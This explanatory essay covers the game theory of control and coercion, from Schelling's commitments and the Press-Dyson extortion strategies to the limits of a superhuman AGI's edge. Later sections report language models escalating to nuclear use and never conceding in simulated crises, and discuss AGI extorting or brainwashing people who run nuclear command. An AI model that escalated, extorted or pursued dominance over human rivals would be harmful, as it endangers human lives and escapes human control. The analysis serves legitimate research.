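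Forced wins in chess resemble the chase and the crowd of cops, although chess has no single ratio to measure. In each case, the winning side has enough speed, force or numbers to counter anything the opponent does, knows the limits of what the opponent can do next, and can see what the opponent has just done. Intelligence might help a side gain this superiority, but once it has it, it doesn't need to predict the opponent's decisions.

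### When the stronger side can't see

In the Colonel Blotto game, seeing the enemy's deployment before choosing his own greatly reduces the force Blotto needs to be certain of winning every field. Suppose there are ten fields, the enemy has 50 units, and forces come in whole units. If Blotto can't see the deployment, he has to send 51 units to every field, or 510 in total, which is more than ten times the enemy's force. If he can see it, he needs one more unit than the enemy on each field, or 60 in total, which is 1.2 times the enemy's force.

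In the cops' game, cops take longer to catch a robber they can't see. Suppose ten dead-end rooms open off a hall, with a cop in the hall and a robber in one of the rooms. A cop who can see the robber catches him in one move. A cop who can't see him has to check the rooms in random order, returning to the hall each time, so he makes the capture on move 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, or move 10 on average. The robber can't change rooms without passing through the hall. Kehagias and colleagues call the ratio between the two times the "cost of visibility", and it grows with the number of rooms. But whenever there are enough cops to catch a robber they can see, the same number can catch an invisible one in a finite average time by moving at random. They still succeed eventually because the robber can't hurt them while they search.

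Isaacs posed a harder version in his 1965 book, in which a monster hunts a princess in a dark room. Shmuel Gal solved it in the late 1970s. In his solution, the princess goes to a random spot, waits there for a time that is neither too short nor too long, and then goes to another. Her random choices protect her, as Even's private coin protects him, because they leave no pattern for the monster to learn.

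Hidden information also undoes forced wins in chess. In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, so an attack that would force mate on an open board may fail because the king has moved out of sight. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) presents Obscuro, the first program to play this game better than the best humans. Besides calculating moves as in ordinary chess, players have to gather information and reason about what the opponent knows. Obscuro shows that a more skilled side can still have a large advantage when information is hidden, though that advantage does not guarantee a win.

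Losing sight of the target hurts an attacker most when it has only one shot. In a 1955 paper, *The Problem of Aiming and Evasion*, Isaacs considered a bomber with excellent aim and a single bomb, attacking a battleship. The ship knows the plane is overhead but doesn't know when the bomb will fall. Aiming and falling take time, so the bomber's information is out of date when the bomb lands. To simplify the problem, Isaacs had the ship move along a row of points, one point left or right at each step.

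With no delay, the bomber would always hit. With a delay of one hop, the ship can be in two places, so it chooses between them by coin flip and the bomber hits half the time. With a delay of two hops, the ship can be in three places. It can make them equally likely at any one moment, which would limit the bomber to a one-in-three chance at that moment. But to do that it has to weight its turns unevenly, and a bomber who waits for the right moment can then hit at least half the time.

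The ship has to settle for a pattern it can keep up indefinitely. Isaacs had it reverse direction with probability x at each hop and otherwise carry on. Two hops after the bomber last saw it, the ship has gone straight on twice with probability (1 − x)², is back at the middle point with probability x, and has turned once and carried on with probability x(1 − x). The bomber will aim at the likeliest point, so the ship makes the two largest chances equal:

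$$x = (1-x)^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{3-\sqrt5}{2} \approx 0.382$$

This number is also the value of the game. The bomber can get as close to a 38.2 percent chance of a hit as he likes, though no strategy reaches it exactly, and the ship can always keep his chance from going higher. Without the two-hop delay, the same bomber with the same perfect aim would be certain to hit.

With enough bombs, the bomber can again be certain of a hit. In the row of points, a delay of n hops leaves n + 1 places the ship could be, so n + 1 bombs are enough. On the open sea, the number needed grows faster with the delay. A ship that moves at 15 meters a second and can turn freely may be anywhere within 900 meters of its last known position after one minute. If each bomb destroys everything within 100 meters, covering that circle takes at least 81 bombs. After two minutes it takes at least 324. A real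 ship turns slowly and can't reach the whole circle, so the true numbers would be smaller, but halving the delay would still help the bomber about as much as quadrupling the number of bombs.

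## Can commitments and threats control an opponent who keeps its options?

While nets, extra bombs and faster vehicles change what an opponent can do, the American economist Thomas Schelling studied how to change what an opponent chooses to do. His book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) describes "strategic moves", in which one player influences the other's choice by changing what the other expects, often by visibly giving up some of its own freedom. This is called commitment. A general who burns the bridge behind his army can't retreat, and an enemy who sees this knows that the army will stand and fight. The enemy can still attack, but attacking is now less attractive.

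### Chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses face. Suppose the drivers are Ann and Ben, with these payoffs (Ann's first):

| | Ben swerves | Ben drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Ann drives straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver has to decide without knowing what the other will do. If Ben drives straight one time in ten, Ann averages −0.1 by swerving. By driving straight she averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10, which is also −0.1, so she has no reason to prefer either. The same is true for Ben if Ann drives straight one time in ten. When both play this way, they crash one time in a hundred. The game also has two equilibria in which one driver always goes straight and the other always swerves, but each wants to be the one who goes straight.

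Now Ann pulls off her steering wheel and throws it out of the window while Ben is watching. Ben can swerve and get −1, or drive straight and get −10. He swerves, and Ann gets 1. She wins because only Ben can still prevent the crash.

A companion result to the earlier deletion proof showed that a player never raises the payoff she can guarantee by losing one of her own options. Throwing out her steering wheel lowers Ann's guarantee, because with it she could always swerve and lose at most 1, and without it she can lose 10. She can expect a better result if Ben saw the wheel go, believes she has no spare, and wants to live. If he wasn't looking, or has just thrown out his own wheel, they crash.

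### Commitment without a common interest

Chicken is not a zero-sum game, because both drivers want to avoid the crash. In a zero-sum game like matching pennies, visibly committing to one move is a mistake. If Even glues his penny down with heads showing, Odd plays tails and wins every round.

Even can also commit to a random choice, for example by announcing that he will flip the penny in private every time. He then wins half the rounds, as he would have without the announcement. By von Neumann's theorem, commitment gives a player no advantage in any zero-sum game. Committing to the best mix earns her exactly the value of the game, and no other mix earns her more.

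Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir studied commitment in general in *Leadership Games with Convex Strategy Sets* (2010). One player, the leader, commits to a mixed strategy, and the other sees the probabilities and picks a best reply. They proved that in two-player games the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as they would be if both moved at once. The payoffs are equal in zero-sum games, but leading can raise the leader's payoff a lot when the players' interests partly overlap.

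Suppose a customs officer decides each morning whether to search a smuggler's van. The officer loses 1 by searching and 5 if contraband gets through. The smuggler gains 1 from a successful run, loses 9 if the officer finds the goods, and gets 0 by staying at home. If neither can commit, the officer searches one day in ten and the smuggler makes a run one day in five, so the officer loses 1 a day on average. We can't expect the smuggler to stop completely, because an officer who is free to choose each morning would then stop searching.

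Now suppose a law makes the officer search on slightly more than one day in ten, chosen at random. The smuggler would lose money on average by making a run, so he stays at home. The officer's average loss falls from 1 a day to just over 0.1, although the officer searches about as often as before. The search days are still secret, but the smuggler now knows that the searches will continue even if he stops smuggling. The gain is possible because both sides prefer a quiet day to one on which the officer catches the smuggler.

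### Brute force and coercion

Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), distinguishes taking what one wants, which Schelling calls brute force, from making someone give it up. In Schelling's example, a tank can cross a busy intersection whatever the other drivers want. The driver of an ordinary car can only threaten a collision, which works if the others see the car, value their own cars or limbs, and are able to stop. The threat is useless against an unmanned vehicle.

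Brute force therefore comes close to treating a conflict as a control problem. A country that uses it needs to know how strong its enemy is, but not what the enemy wants or fears. However, brute force can only achieve goals that don't require the enemy's cooperation. In Schelling's example of unarmed combat, a strong enough fighter can knock a man out, but to get him to walk to jail, the fighter needs a hold that hurts when the man resists and eases when he complies.

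Coercion works through the opponent's choice, so it needs more knowledge than removing the opponent's options does. The coercer has to know what the opponent values. The opponent has to understand what the coercer wants and believe that complying will prevent the harm, because someone who expects to die either way has no reason to obey. Schelling adds that the two sides' interests must not be completely opposed. If each side's pain were the other's greatest pleasure, they would have nothing to bargain about and would just hurt each other, so coercion is impossible in a zero-sum game.

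The same attack can be coercion for some people and brute force for others. Schelling gives the example of the early air raids on London in 1940. The bombs could frighten Londoners into staying away from work, but a few casualties were not going to change Churchill's decisions. For him, the workers' absence was a loss of production, much like damage to railway lines. Similarly, soldiers who run from an attack have been coerced, while their general has lost an option. An attacker can therefore disarm a government by coercing the people who carry out its orders, but the attacker's control over the government then depends on guessing correctly what those people will do.

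Biddle, in *Coercion Theory* (2020), a guide for military officers, describes Schelling's two kinds of coercion. Deterrence uses a threat to stop an opponent from starting something, and compellence uses one to make an opponent do something. Deterrence can work by threatening punishment or by convincing the opponent that an attack would fail, which is called denial. Compellence is usually harder because the target has to give in visibly. Biddle cites Alexander Downes's review of five studies, which found that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time.

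In all these cases the target chooses how to respond, and it may be able to coerce in return. Biddle gives the example of the Vietnam War, in which the United States tried in the 1960s to coerce the far weaker North Vietnam. North Vietnam ended up coercing the United States by making victory require greater sacrifices than Americans were willing to accept.

### Threats that leave something to chance

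A threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would ruin the side that made it, as with a threat of nuclear war against an opponent with a secure second strike. Schelling's solution was to threaten a risk of disaster, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". If two mountaineers are roped together, neither can convincingly threaten to jump, but one can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge, where a slip would kill both.

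Suppose the target loses 1 by giving in, each side loses 10 in a disaster, and neither loses anything if the target refuses and no disaster follows. If the target believes that refusing carries a risk r of disaster, its expected loss from refusing is 10r, so it should give in when r is more than 10 percent. A 15 percent risk is therefore enough, and the threatening side doesn't have to convince the target that it would choose certain disaster.

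The threatening side still has to estimate what the target will do. If it gains 1 when the target gives in, and the chance of that is y, its average gain is

$$y - 10r(1-y)$$

If refusal carries a 15 percent risk of disaster, the threat is worth making when y, the probability that the target yields, is more than 60 percent. If refusal makes disaster certain, y has to be more than 91 percent. A smaller risk makes the threat safer to use, but it also makes refusing safer. If the target would actually lose 2 by giving in, a 15 percent risk isn't enough to make it yield, and the threatening side has put itself in danger for nothing. The target can also raise the risk itself by moving closer to the edge. Schelling described such crises as a "competition in risk taking", and a player can win against a stronger opponent by being more willing to take the risk.

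### Why stronger coercers may fail more often

Before the Soviet Union invaded Finland in 1939, Stalin tried to use threats to get islands, a naval base and a new border that would protect Leningrad. Todd Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes how Soviet negotiators pointed at a map and repeatedly asked, "would you perhaps give up this island?" The Finns saw that they were being tested and refused to play along. Neither side conceded enough to reach a deal, and the war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers. The Soviet Union gained more territory than it had asked for, but it had to fight for it instead of getting it by threats alone, as it had hoped.

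Sechser explains such failures with a simple game. The target holds something worth 1. The coercer demands a share of it, and the target either hands that share over or fights. In a war the coercer wins everything with probability p, and both sides suffer losses whoever wins. A target whose losses would be c expects 1 − p − c from fighting, so it accepts any demand up to p + c. A coercer that knows c demands exactly p + c and never has to fight.

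Usually the coercer doesn't know c. Suppose the target may be "weak", with high war costs, or "tough", with low ones. The coercer can make a safe demand that both types would accept or a larger one that only a weak target would accept. The numbers below follow Sechser's assumption that a more powerful coercer suffers less in a war and inflicts more damage.

| | Evenly matched coercer | Stronger coercer |
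|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning a war | 50% | 60% |
| Coercer's cost of war | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Tough target's cost of war | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Weak target's cost of war | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Safe demand | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Risky demand | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Risky demand pays if the chance of a tough target is below | 25% | 40% |

Suppose the target has a 30 percent chance of being tough. The evenly matched coercer makes the safe demand, gets 0.6, and always succeeds. The stronger coercer demands everything. It gets 1.0 from a weak target and a war worth 0.5 to it from a tough one, for an average of 0.85, which is more than the 0.8 it could get safely. Its threats fail 30 percent of the time because the larger demand is worth the risk of war. In this model, a low success rate can therefore be a sign of strength.

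The possibility of another crisis makes a weak target harder to coerce. If it refuses now, the coercer may take it for a tough one and ask for less next time. If a second dispute is worth half as much as the first, after allowing for delay and the chance that it never happens, the most a weak target will hand over to the stronger coercer falls from 1.0 to 0.9. Coercers do better if they can convincingly promise to make no further demands, which is difficult for a side whose power is growing.

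Sechser supports the argument with a database of 210 coercive episodes between 1918 and 2001, and reports that coercers with an advantage in nuclear weapons tend to fail more. The support from other kinds of military power is less clear, because his chapter also reports that threats succeed less often when the target has the military advantage, which fits the usual view that strength helps. The nuclear result fits his model, but also the simpler idea that targets don't believe nuclear threats over limited stakes. Success rates alone can't separate these explanations, because they don't show how much each coercer demanded.

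### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

The mathematics of repeated games offers a more precise kind of control over an opponent who keeps its options. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players cooperates or defects. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent* (2012), William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that when the game is repeated many times, one player can fix a relation between the two average scores whatever the other does. An "extortionate" player can, for example, enforce

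$$s_X - 1 = 3\,(s_Y - 1)$$

where s_X is the extortioner's average score and s_Y is the victim's. The extortioner then gets three times as much as the victim of anything above 1, the score for mutual defection. To do this, the extortioner only has to remember the previous round and cooperate with these probabilities:

| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
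| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the victim cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If the victim always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 in the long run. The victim averages 3 × 7/11, or 1.91, and the extortioner averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11, or 3.73. If the victim always defects, both average 1. A victim who only tries to raise his own score will therefore learn to cooperate every time, which gives the extortioner the highest score the strategy can produce.

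The extortioner controls the ratio between the gains but not their size. By defecting, the victim gives up 0.91 a round and deprives the extortioner of 2.73. Press and Dyson pointed out that extorting a player who understands this becomes an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Sechser's model of coercion also uses the ultimatum game. Extortion fails against another extortioner too, because neither will cooperate after a round in which both defected, so both soon get only 1 a round.

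Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski tested the strategies on people in *Extortion Subdues Human Players But Is Finally Punished in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Volunteers played many rounds against computer programs, some extortionate and some generous. The extortionate programs scored higher than the people they played against, as the theory predicts. But the people refused to cooperate fully, which reduced their own earnings and reduced the programs' earnings by more. In the end, the generous programs earned more than the extortionate ones. Extortion guaranteed that a program would outscore its opponent, but the program's earnings still depended on how much the opponent cooperated.

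### Commitment races

If the first driver to throw out the wheel wins, both drivers want to be first. In a 2019 essay, *The Commitment Races Problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that this could lead rational agents into disaster. An agent that learns of an opponent's commitment has a reason to give in to it, so learning of it can be a disadvantage. Each side is therefore tempted to commit before it has looked, or even before it has thought carefully. If both do this, their commitments may be incompatible. Kokotajlo worried that advanced AI systems might be especially prone to this, since they might bind themselves more firmly than people can.

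Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, replied that such races happen only if agents give in to whoever commits first. Suppose two agents have 10 dollars to divide, and one of them commits to demanding 6. If the other thinks 5 each is fair, it can accept with a probability just below 5/6. The first agent then gets slightly less than 5 on average, so it gains nothing by committing early. But the second agent must itself commit to this mixed strategy, and keep to it even when refusing loses it money.

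This policy hurts both sides when they honestly disagree about what is fair. Suppose each thinks it deserves 6 of the 10 dollars. An agent that receives a demand for 6 believes the other is entitled to only 4, so it accepts with a probability just below 4/6. More than a third of the deals collapse, although neither side is trying to bully the other. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have proposed a way to limit the damage when bargaining fails. Rivals who act through representatives could instruct them to treat some harmless outcome as if it were the disastrous one, so that a clash would do less harm.

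### Handing a threat to a machine

A government can commit itself to a threat by letting a computer carry it out. A leader who has threatened nuclear war can still back down, but an automatic launch system follows its program whether or not retaliation would follow. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) warn that states might use such systems for conquest, by invading a neighbor and then threatening anyone who came to help. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Dead Hand during the Cold War, but for defense. If it detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and had lost contact with the country's leaders, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker.

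Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested the idea with survey experiments on two samples of the British public (800 and about 1,060 people) and on 117 members of Parliament. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version Putin keeps control of the launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically.

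In the first public survey, automating the threat raised the average estimate of the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by about 12 percentage points. The share of people strongly opposed to crossing Putin's line rose from 10.9 to 20 percent. The second survey left out a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

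The members of Parliament, who were the respondents closest to a real decision, reacted differently. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both versions, yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for a new technology, or may have thought that an automatic system would make it easier to justify backing down to voters. Their August article reports that automation made the threats more credible, without this qualification about the members of Parliament.

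The experiment also left out one of the main difficulties, which is convincing the target that the system is switched on. It told respondents that British and American intelligence had confirmed this. A real target would have to find out for itself, and if it didn't believe the announcement, the system would add the risk of an accident without adding any pressure. In the first survey, the public rated an accidental launch about 13 points more likely when the threat was automated.

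AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) doubts that leaders would ever commit to letting AI launch nuclear weapons. It argues that politicians, and authoritarian rulers most of all, don't want to give up the most important decision of their lives. American law calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and in 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch. This reluctance is a real obstacle, though a weaker one for a government that is already losing a war.

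### Simulated nuclear crises between AI models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports an experiment at King's College London in which language models played these games against each other as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which newer models have since overtaken. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war, and neither model could see what the other was choosing.

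At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, though the summary from King's College London gives that figure as the share of scenarios in which the models threatened nuclear strikes. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level actions for which Payne could observe the next move. No model chose any of the eight available forms of concession in any game, even when it was losing badly.

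A reputation for keeping promises did not bring stability. When Claude played a copy of itself, each side had good reason to believe the other's threats, but the game reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended by turn 7. GPT-5.2 had a reputation for restraint, and in games without a deadline its opponents took advantage of it and won every time. In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 won 75 percent of the time. In one of them, Claude was far ahead on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Its past behavior had predicted its actions well until the deadline meant that continued restraint would lose the game.

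To represent accidents, the simulation had a small probability on each turn of replacing a model's action with a more aggressive one. The models reached full strategic nuclear war three times. In two of those cases the program had escalated a choice by GPT-5.2, and in the third Gemini chose full nuclear war itself. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that some of the study's totals count these accidents as actions by the models. Payne's text does explain what happened in the two cases, and GPT-5.2 had itself chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. But the criticism is right about full nuclear war, the rarest and most alarming result, because a model deliberately chose it only once.

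The instructions may also have pushed the models toward escalation. Claude explained one of its nuclear threats by citing its "role as aggressor" and an instruction that the opportunity might not come again. The study had no human players for comparison, but Payne cites Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who found that language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That makes it less likely that the game alone explains the results. However, Schelling's theory of coercion is about opponents with something real to lose, and a model in a simulation has nothing real to lose.

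League and Dawson (*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, 2026) ran their own nuclear wargame with AI players and concluded that nobody yet knows where AI escalation comes from. Matlin (*Position*, 2026) goes further and argues that no wargame using language models should inform military planning or policy without a safety case that others can audit. Matlin warns that a model may decide both what a player attempts and what happens as a result, so escalation can come from the referee as well as the players. For now, Matlin would use such games to look for failures in AI systems that will influence real decisions.

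## Is the contest for dominance itself a game with a limited edge?

A threat leaves the decision with the opponent, so a side that wants certainty has to go back to removing options. But nets take time to lay, and meanwhile the submarine can still go anywhere. Its captain can be as unpredictable then as he would have been later.

The regress argument against option removal is that an agent must first win a contest in which the opponent still has the options the agent wants to take away. If unpredictability limits the stronger side's edge in the original game, it ought to limit it in this earlier contest too. Removing options in that contest would first require winning an even earlier one.

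### The two-stage game

Suppose in each round of matching pennies Even flips his coin in one of two rooms. Odd has one hidden camera, which she has to install before he picks a room. If he flips in the room with the camera, she sees the coin and wins. Otherwise she has to guess and wins half the time. Even picks the room at random, so Odd wins ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾ of the rounds.

Even's unpredictability has moved one stage earlier, as the argument claims. Odd still gains, because she used to win only half the rounds. The general version is

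$$V = pD + (1-p)F$$

where p is the chance of winning the struggle for dominance, D is the value of dominance and F is the value after a failed attempt. If leaving the opponent alone is worth L, an attempt pays when

$$p > \frac{L-F}{D-F}$$

For Odd, F and L are both ½, so any chance of success is worth taking. If Even finds the useless camera and takes her stake as a penalty, F falls to 0 and she needs p above ½, which one camera doesn't give her. If he also makes her pay a fine equal to the stake, F is −½ and she needs p above two thirds. A side that already does well also needs better odds, because it has more to lose. If dominance is worth 1 and failure 0, a side that gets 0.8 by leaving its rival alone should attempt dominance only if its chance of success is above 80 percent.

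Following the regress further back doesn't always weaken the stronger side. Suppose Odd can first toss a coin for a second camera, so that she could watch both rooms. Half the time she gets it and wins every round, and otherwise she wins three quarters of them, so her average rises to 7/8. If she can toss again after losing the first toss, her average rises to 15/16. Skill can't improve her chances in any toss, but enough tosses would bring her as close to certainty as she likes, because losing one leaves her no worse off.

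The opposite happens when she needs every step to succeed. If dominance takes ten successes in a row and each has a 90 percent chance, she succeeds only 35 percent of the time. A plan to disarm a government is probably more like this chain than like Odd's free tosses, since a failed step can reveal the plan.

The regress also ends if the stronger side wins the earlier contest by force of numbers. If Odd arrives with two cameras, Even's choice of room doesn't matter. Odd may have bought the second camera long before the game, when nobody was trying to stop her. But rivals sometimes contest the build-up itself. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China to build AGI as a series of strategic interactions.

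### What no intelligence can predict

The regress argument depends on the claim that some choices defeat any amount of skill. The political scientist James Fearon defends that claim in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. He asks what artificial general intelligence (AGI) could not do, using the term to include machines far beyond human ability.

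One of his answers is that a general can choose among several lines of attack by flipping coins in private, so that AGI can't anticipate the choice before the order goes out. In classical physics, anyone who knew the coin's motion in enough detail could predict the result, but nobody outside the room has that information.

Fearon also cites a RAND working paper by Edward Geist and Alvin Moon, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), which discusses limits set by the laws of physics and by computational complexity (how much calculation a problem requires). For example, a planner who compares every possible order of visiting 10 ports has about 3.6 million to check, and with 20 ports about 2.4 billion billion. Computational limits are less firm than the limit on guessing a coin toss, because a better method can often avoid most of the checking, while no method can work out how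 a coin landed from unrelated information.

*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* turns the idea into a theorem by proving that four assumptions can't all be true together: that a person can be strategically unpredictable, that the person has access to the machine's strategy, that the person is rational, and that the machine is superhuman. Matching pennies shows the kind of conflict involved, since no machine can win more than half the rounds on average against a person who chooses by flipping a fair coin in private. But a machine that can't beat a coin could still be far ahead of people at designing weapons or breaking into computers.

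People who choose without a coin are easier to predict, though it isn't clear how much easier. Heninger argued that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and asked whether chaos in the whole brain could amplify atomic uncertainty enough to affect what a person does. The answer isn't obvious, because the same neurons can also behave non-chaotically, but Even doesn't need to know it if he chooses by flipping his penny.

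Fearon also argues that p, the chance of success, is hard to estimate. An operation against a rival's forces usually happens once and nobody can rehearse it in full, so planners have no real test data and must rely on models full of assumptions. Fearon grants that AGI might improve the models, but thinks it would be very difficult to tell whether it had. This matters most to the side that needs a chance above 80 percent, because it would have to tell a real 90 percent from a real 60 percent without ever having tried the operation.

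### Seeing instead of predicting

Odd's camera doesn't predict anything. If she sees Even's choice with probability s and otherwise has to guess, her chance of winning a round is

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2} = \frac{1+s}{2}$$

With nine cameras for ten rooms, s is 0.9 and she wins 95 percent of rounds. Even's coin is still fair and unpredictable, but his protection came from keeping the result secret, and a stronger opponent can attack that secrecy directly.

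Fearon's general has the same weakness, because the coin protects him only until the defender can see which way his troops are going. Suppose he flips it to choose between a northern and a southern bridge, and his column needs ten hours to reach either one. If the defender needs six hours to move her reserves, she can wait up to four hours for her scouts to report which road he took. If they report in that time, she can meet him at the right bridge every time. If they need five hours, she has to commit her reserves before they report, and she will be wrong half the time.

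The stronger side can therefore use its intelligence to build better sensors and faster reserves. Isaacs's bomber faced the same problem of delay and would certainly have hit the ship if his bomb had landed instantly.

The opponent can try to delay revealing its choice, or hide the choice while sending it. Fearon suggests that printed tables of random codes, held only by sender and receiver, could help protect military orders. Suppose the general's order is 0 for north or 1 for south, and the next entry in the table is a random 0 or 1. The sender transmits 0 if the two digits match and 1 if they differ. Whatever the order is, the transmitted digit is 0 half the time, so even an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power learns nothing from it. But if a spy photographs the table, the eavesdropper can use it to read the order as soon as it is sent.

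Fearon accepts that people are a weak point, and he isn't sure what could be done if AGI could identify and then brainwash or extort the people who run a rival's nuclear command system. He says such an ability would create problems far larger than the military one. That is probably true, but it doesn't help the regress argument, because an agent that controls the general doesn't need to predict how the coin will land.

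Even can also use decoys. Suppose he sets out two pennies in view of the camera, one showing heads and one showing tails, and flips a third coin inside a closed box to decide which of them counts. Odd now sees both pennies perfectly, but she is back to winning half the rounds unless she can see inside the box.

Odd and Even also compete over how much Odd can see. By the regress argument, Even can be unpredictable in this contest too, but the two sides need not be evenly matched. Adding cameras keeps raising s, and Odd may be able to afford one for every room when Even can't afford another room. Whether the weaker side can keep its last decision private long enough depends on each side's equipment, and the stronger side's will often be better.

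### Small edges over many rounds

A small edge in each round can also become a large edge over the whole contest. Suppose the stronger side wins each round with probability p, the winner takes one unit from the loser, and play continues until one side has nothing left. This is the gambler's ruin problem.

Let h(k) be the stronger side's chance of ending with everything when it holds k of the N units in play, and let q = 1 − p. After the next round it holds k + 1 units with probability p and k − 1 with probability q, so

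$$h(k) = p\,h(k+1) + q\,h(k-1)$$

Rearranging this gives

$$h(k+1) - h(k) = \frac{q}{p}\,\bigl(h(k) - h(k-1)\bigr)$$

Each further unit therefore improves its chance by q/p times as much as the unit before. The chance is 0 with no units and 1 with all N, and adding up the steps shows that if both sides start with n units, the stronger side wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+(q/p)^n}$$

With p at 55 percent, the results are as follows.

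| Units each side starts with | Chance that the stronger side ruins the other | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 1 |
| 5 | 73% | 23 |
| 10 | 88% | 76 |
| 20 | 98% | 193 |

Odd gets an edge of this size by seeing Even's coin one time in ten. Over enough rounds, that ruins Even almost as surely as seeing the coin every time would.

Repeated play helps only a player who already has an edge. If Even's coin stays private, p is ½ in every round, and each side's chance of ruin is one half no matter how many units they both start with. Playing longer therefore doesn't help Odd, however clever it is.

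Deeper reserves can eliminate an opponent when skill can't, if the stronger side can accept some risk of its own ruin. In a fair game, a side with 100 units ruins a side with 10 in ten cases out of eleven and is ruined itself in the other. Its average gain is still zero, because it wins 10 units ten times for every time it loses 100.

All this assumes many rounds, losses that the stronger side can survive, and an opponent who can't leave or change the rules. Each assumption does a lot of work:

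- If the opponent can leave after ten rounds, he loses only one of his ten units on average.
- If he can stake all ten units on a single round, his chance of winning everything rises from 12 percent to 45 percent.
- If every round also carries a 1 percent risk of a disaster that destroys both sides, they get through 76 rounds without one only 47 percent of the time.

A player at a disadvantage does best to stake everything on one round, since each extra round makes the other side's edge more likely to decide the outcome. In war, this requires a way to force a decision at once, which many weaker states don't have. A guerrilla army comes closer to choosing which rounds to play. It breaks off when the fighting goes badly and comes back later, so the stronger army has trouble making it play the rounds it would lose.

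### What extra effort buys

Economists use a shortcut for struggles too complicated to follow round by round. A contest success function turns the effort each side puts in into a chance of winning. The best-known comes from Gordon Tullock's work on people who compete for a prize such as a government favor. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares it with an alternative better suited to some wars. If the sides put in efforts C₁ and C₂, Tullock's formula gives the first side a chance of

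$$p_1 = \frac{C_1^m}{C_1^m + C_2^m}$$

Hirshleifer's "mass effect parameter", m, measures how decisive an advantage in effort is. A side that puts in three times its opponent's effort wins 75 percent of the time when m is 1 and 99 percent of the time when m is 4.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with three times the effort | Effort needed for a 99% chance, as a multiple of the opponent's |
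|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 99 |
| 2 | 90% | 9.9 |
| 4 | 99% | 3.2 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 1.6 |

The gambler's ruin formula has the same form as Tullock's. Multiplying its top and bottom by pⁿ gives pⁿ/(pⁿ + qⁿ), which is Tullock's formula with the two chances of winning a round in place of the efforts and n in place of m. So if effort has a decisiveness of 1 in each round and each side's effort stays constant, a war of attrition with four units each has a decisiveness of 4. m can therefore be read as the number of losses it takes to finish either side. A contest that one blow settles has a low m unless effort counts for a great deal in that blow.

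In the limit of infinite m, the larger side always wins, as Hirshleifer notes it does in the standard equations of combat that Frederick Lanchester published in 1916. At any finite m, the weaker side keeps some chance of winning as long as it makes some effort, so the contest never passes the strict test for control, though it can come close enough for most purposes.

Hirshleifer thought Tullock's formula fitted idealized battles, with open ground, full information and weapons that never flag. For a world with refuges, imperfect information and tired victors he proposed a formula based on the difference between the efforts:

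$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,k(C_2-C_1)}}$$

With k at 0.04, a side that puts in 30 against 10 wins 69 percent of the time, and one that puts in 300 against 100 wins 99.97 percent of the time. The ratio is 3 to 1 in both cases, but the gap is ten times larger in the second. A side that puts in nothing against 100 still has a 1.8 percent chance of winning, or keeps 1.8 percent of the spoils, because a victor can't find and take everything.

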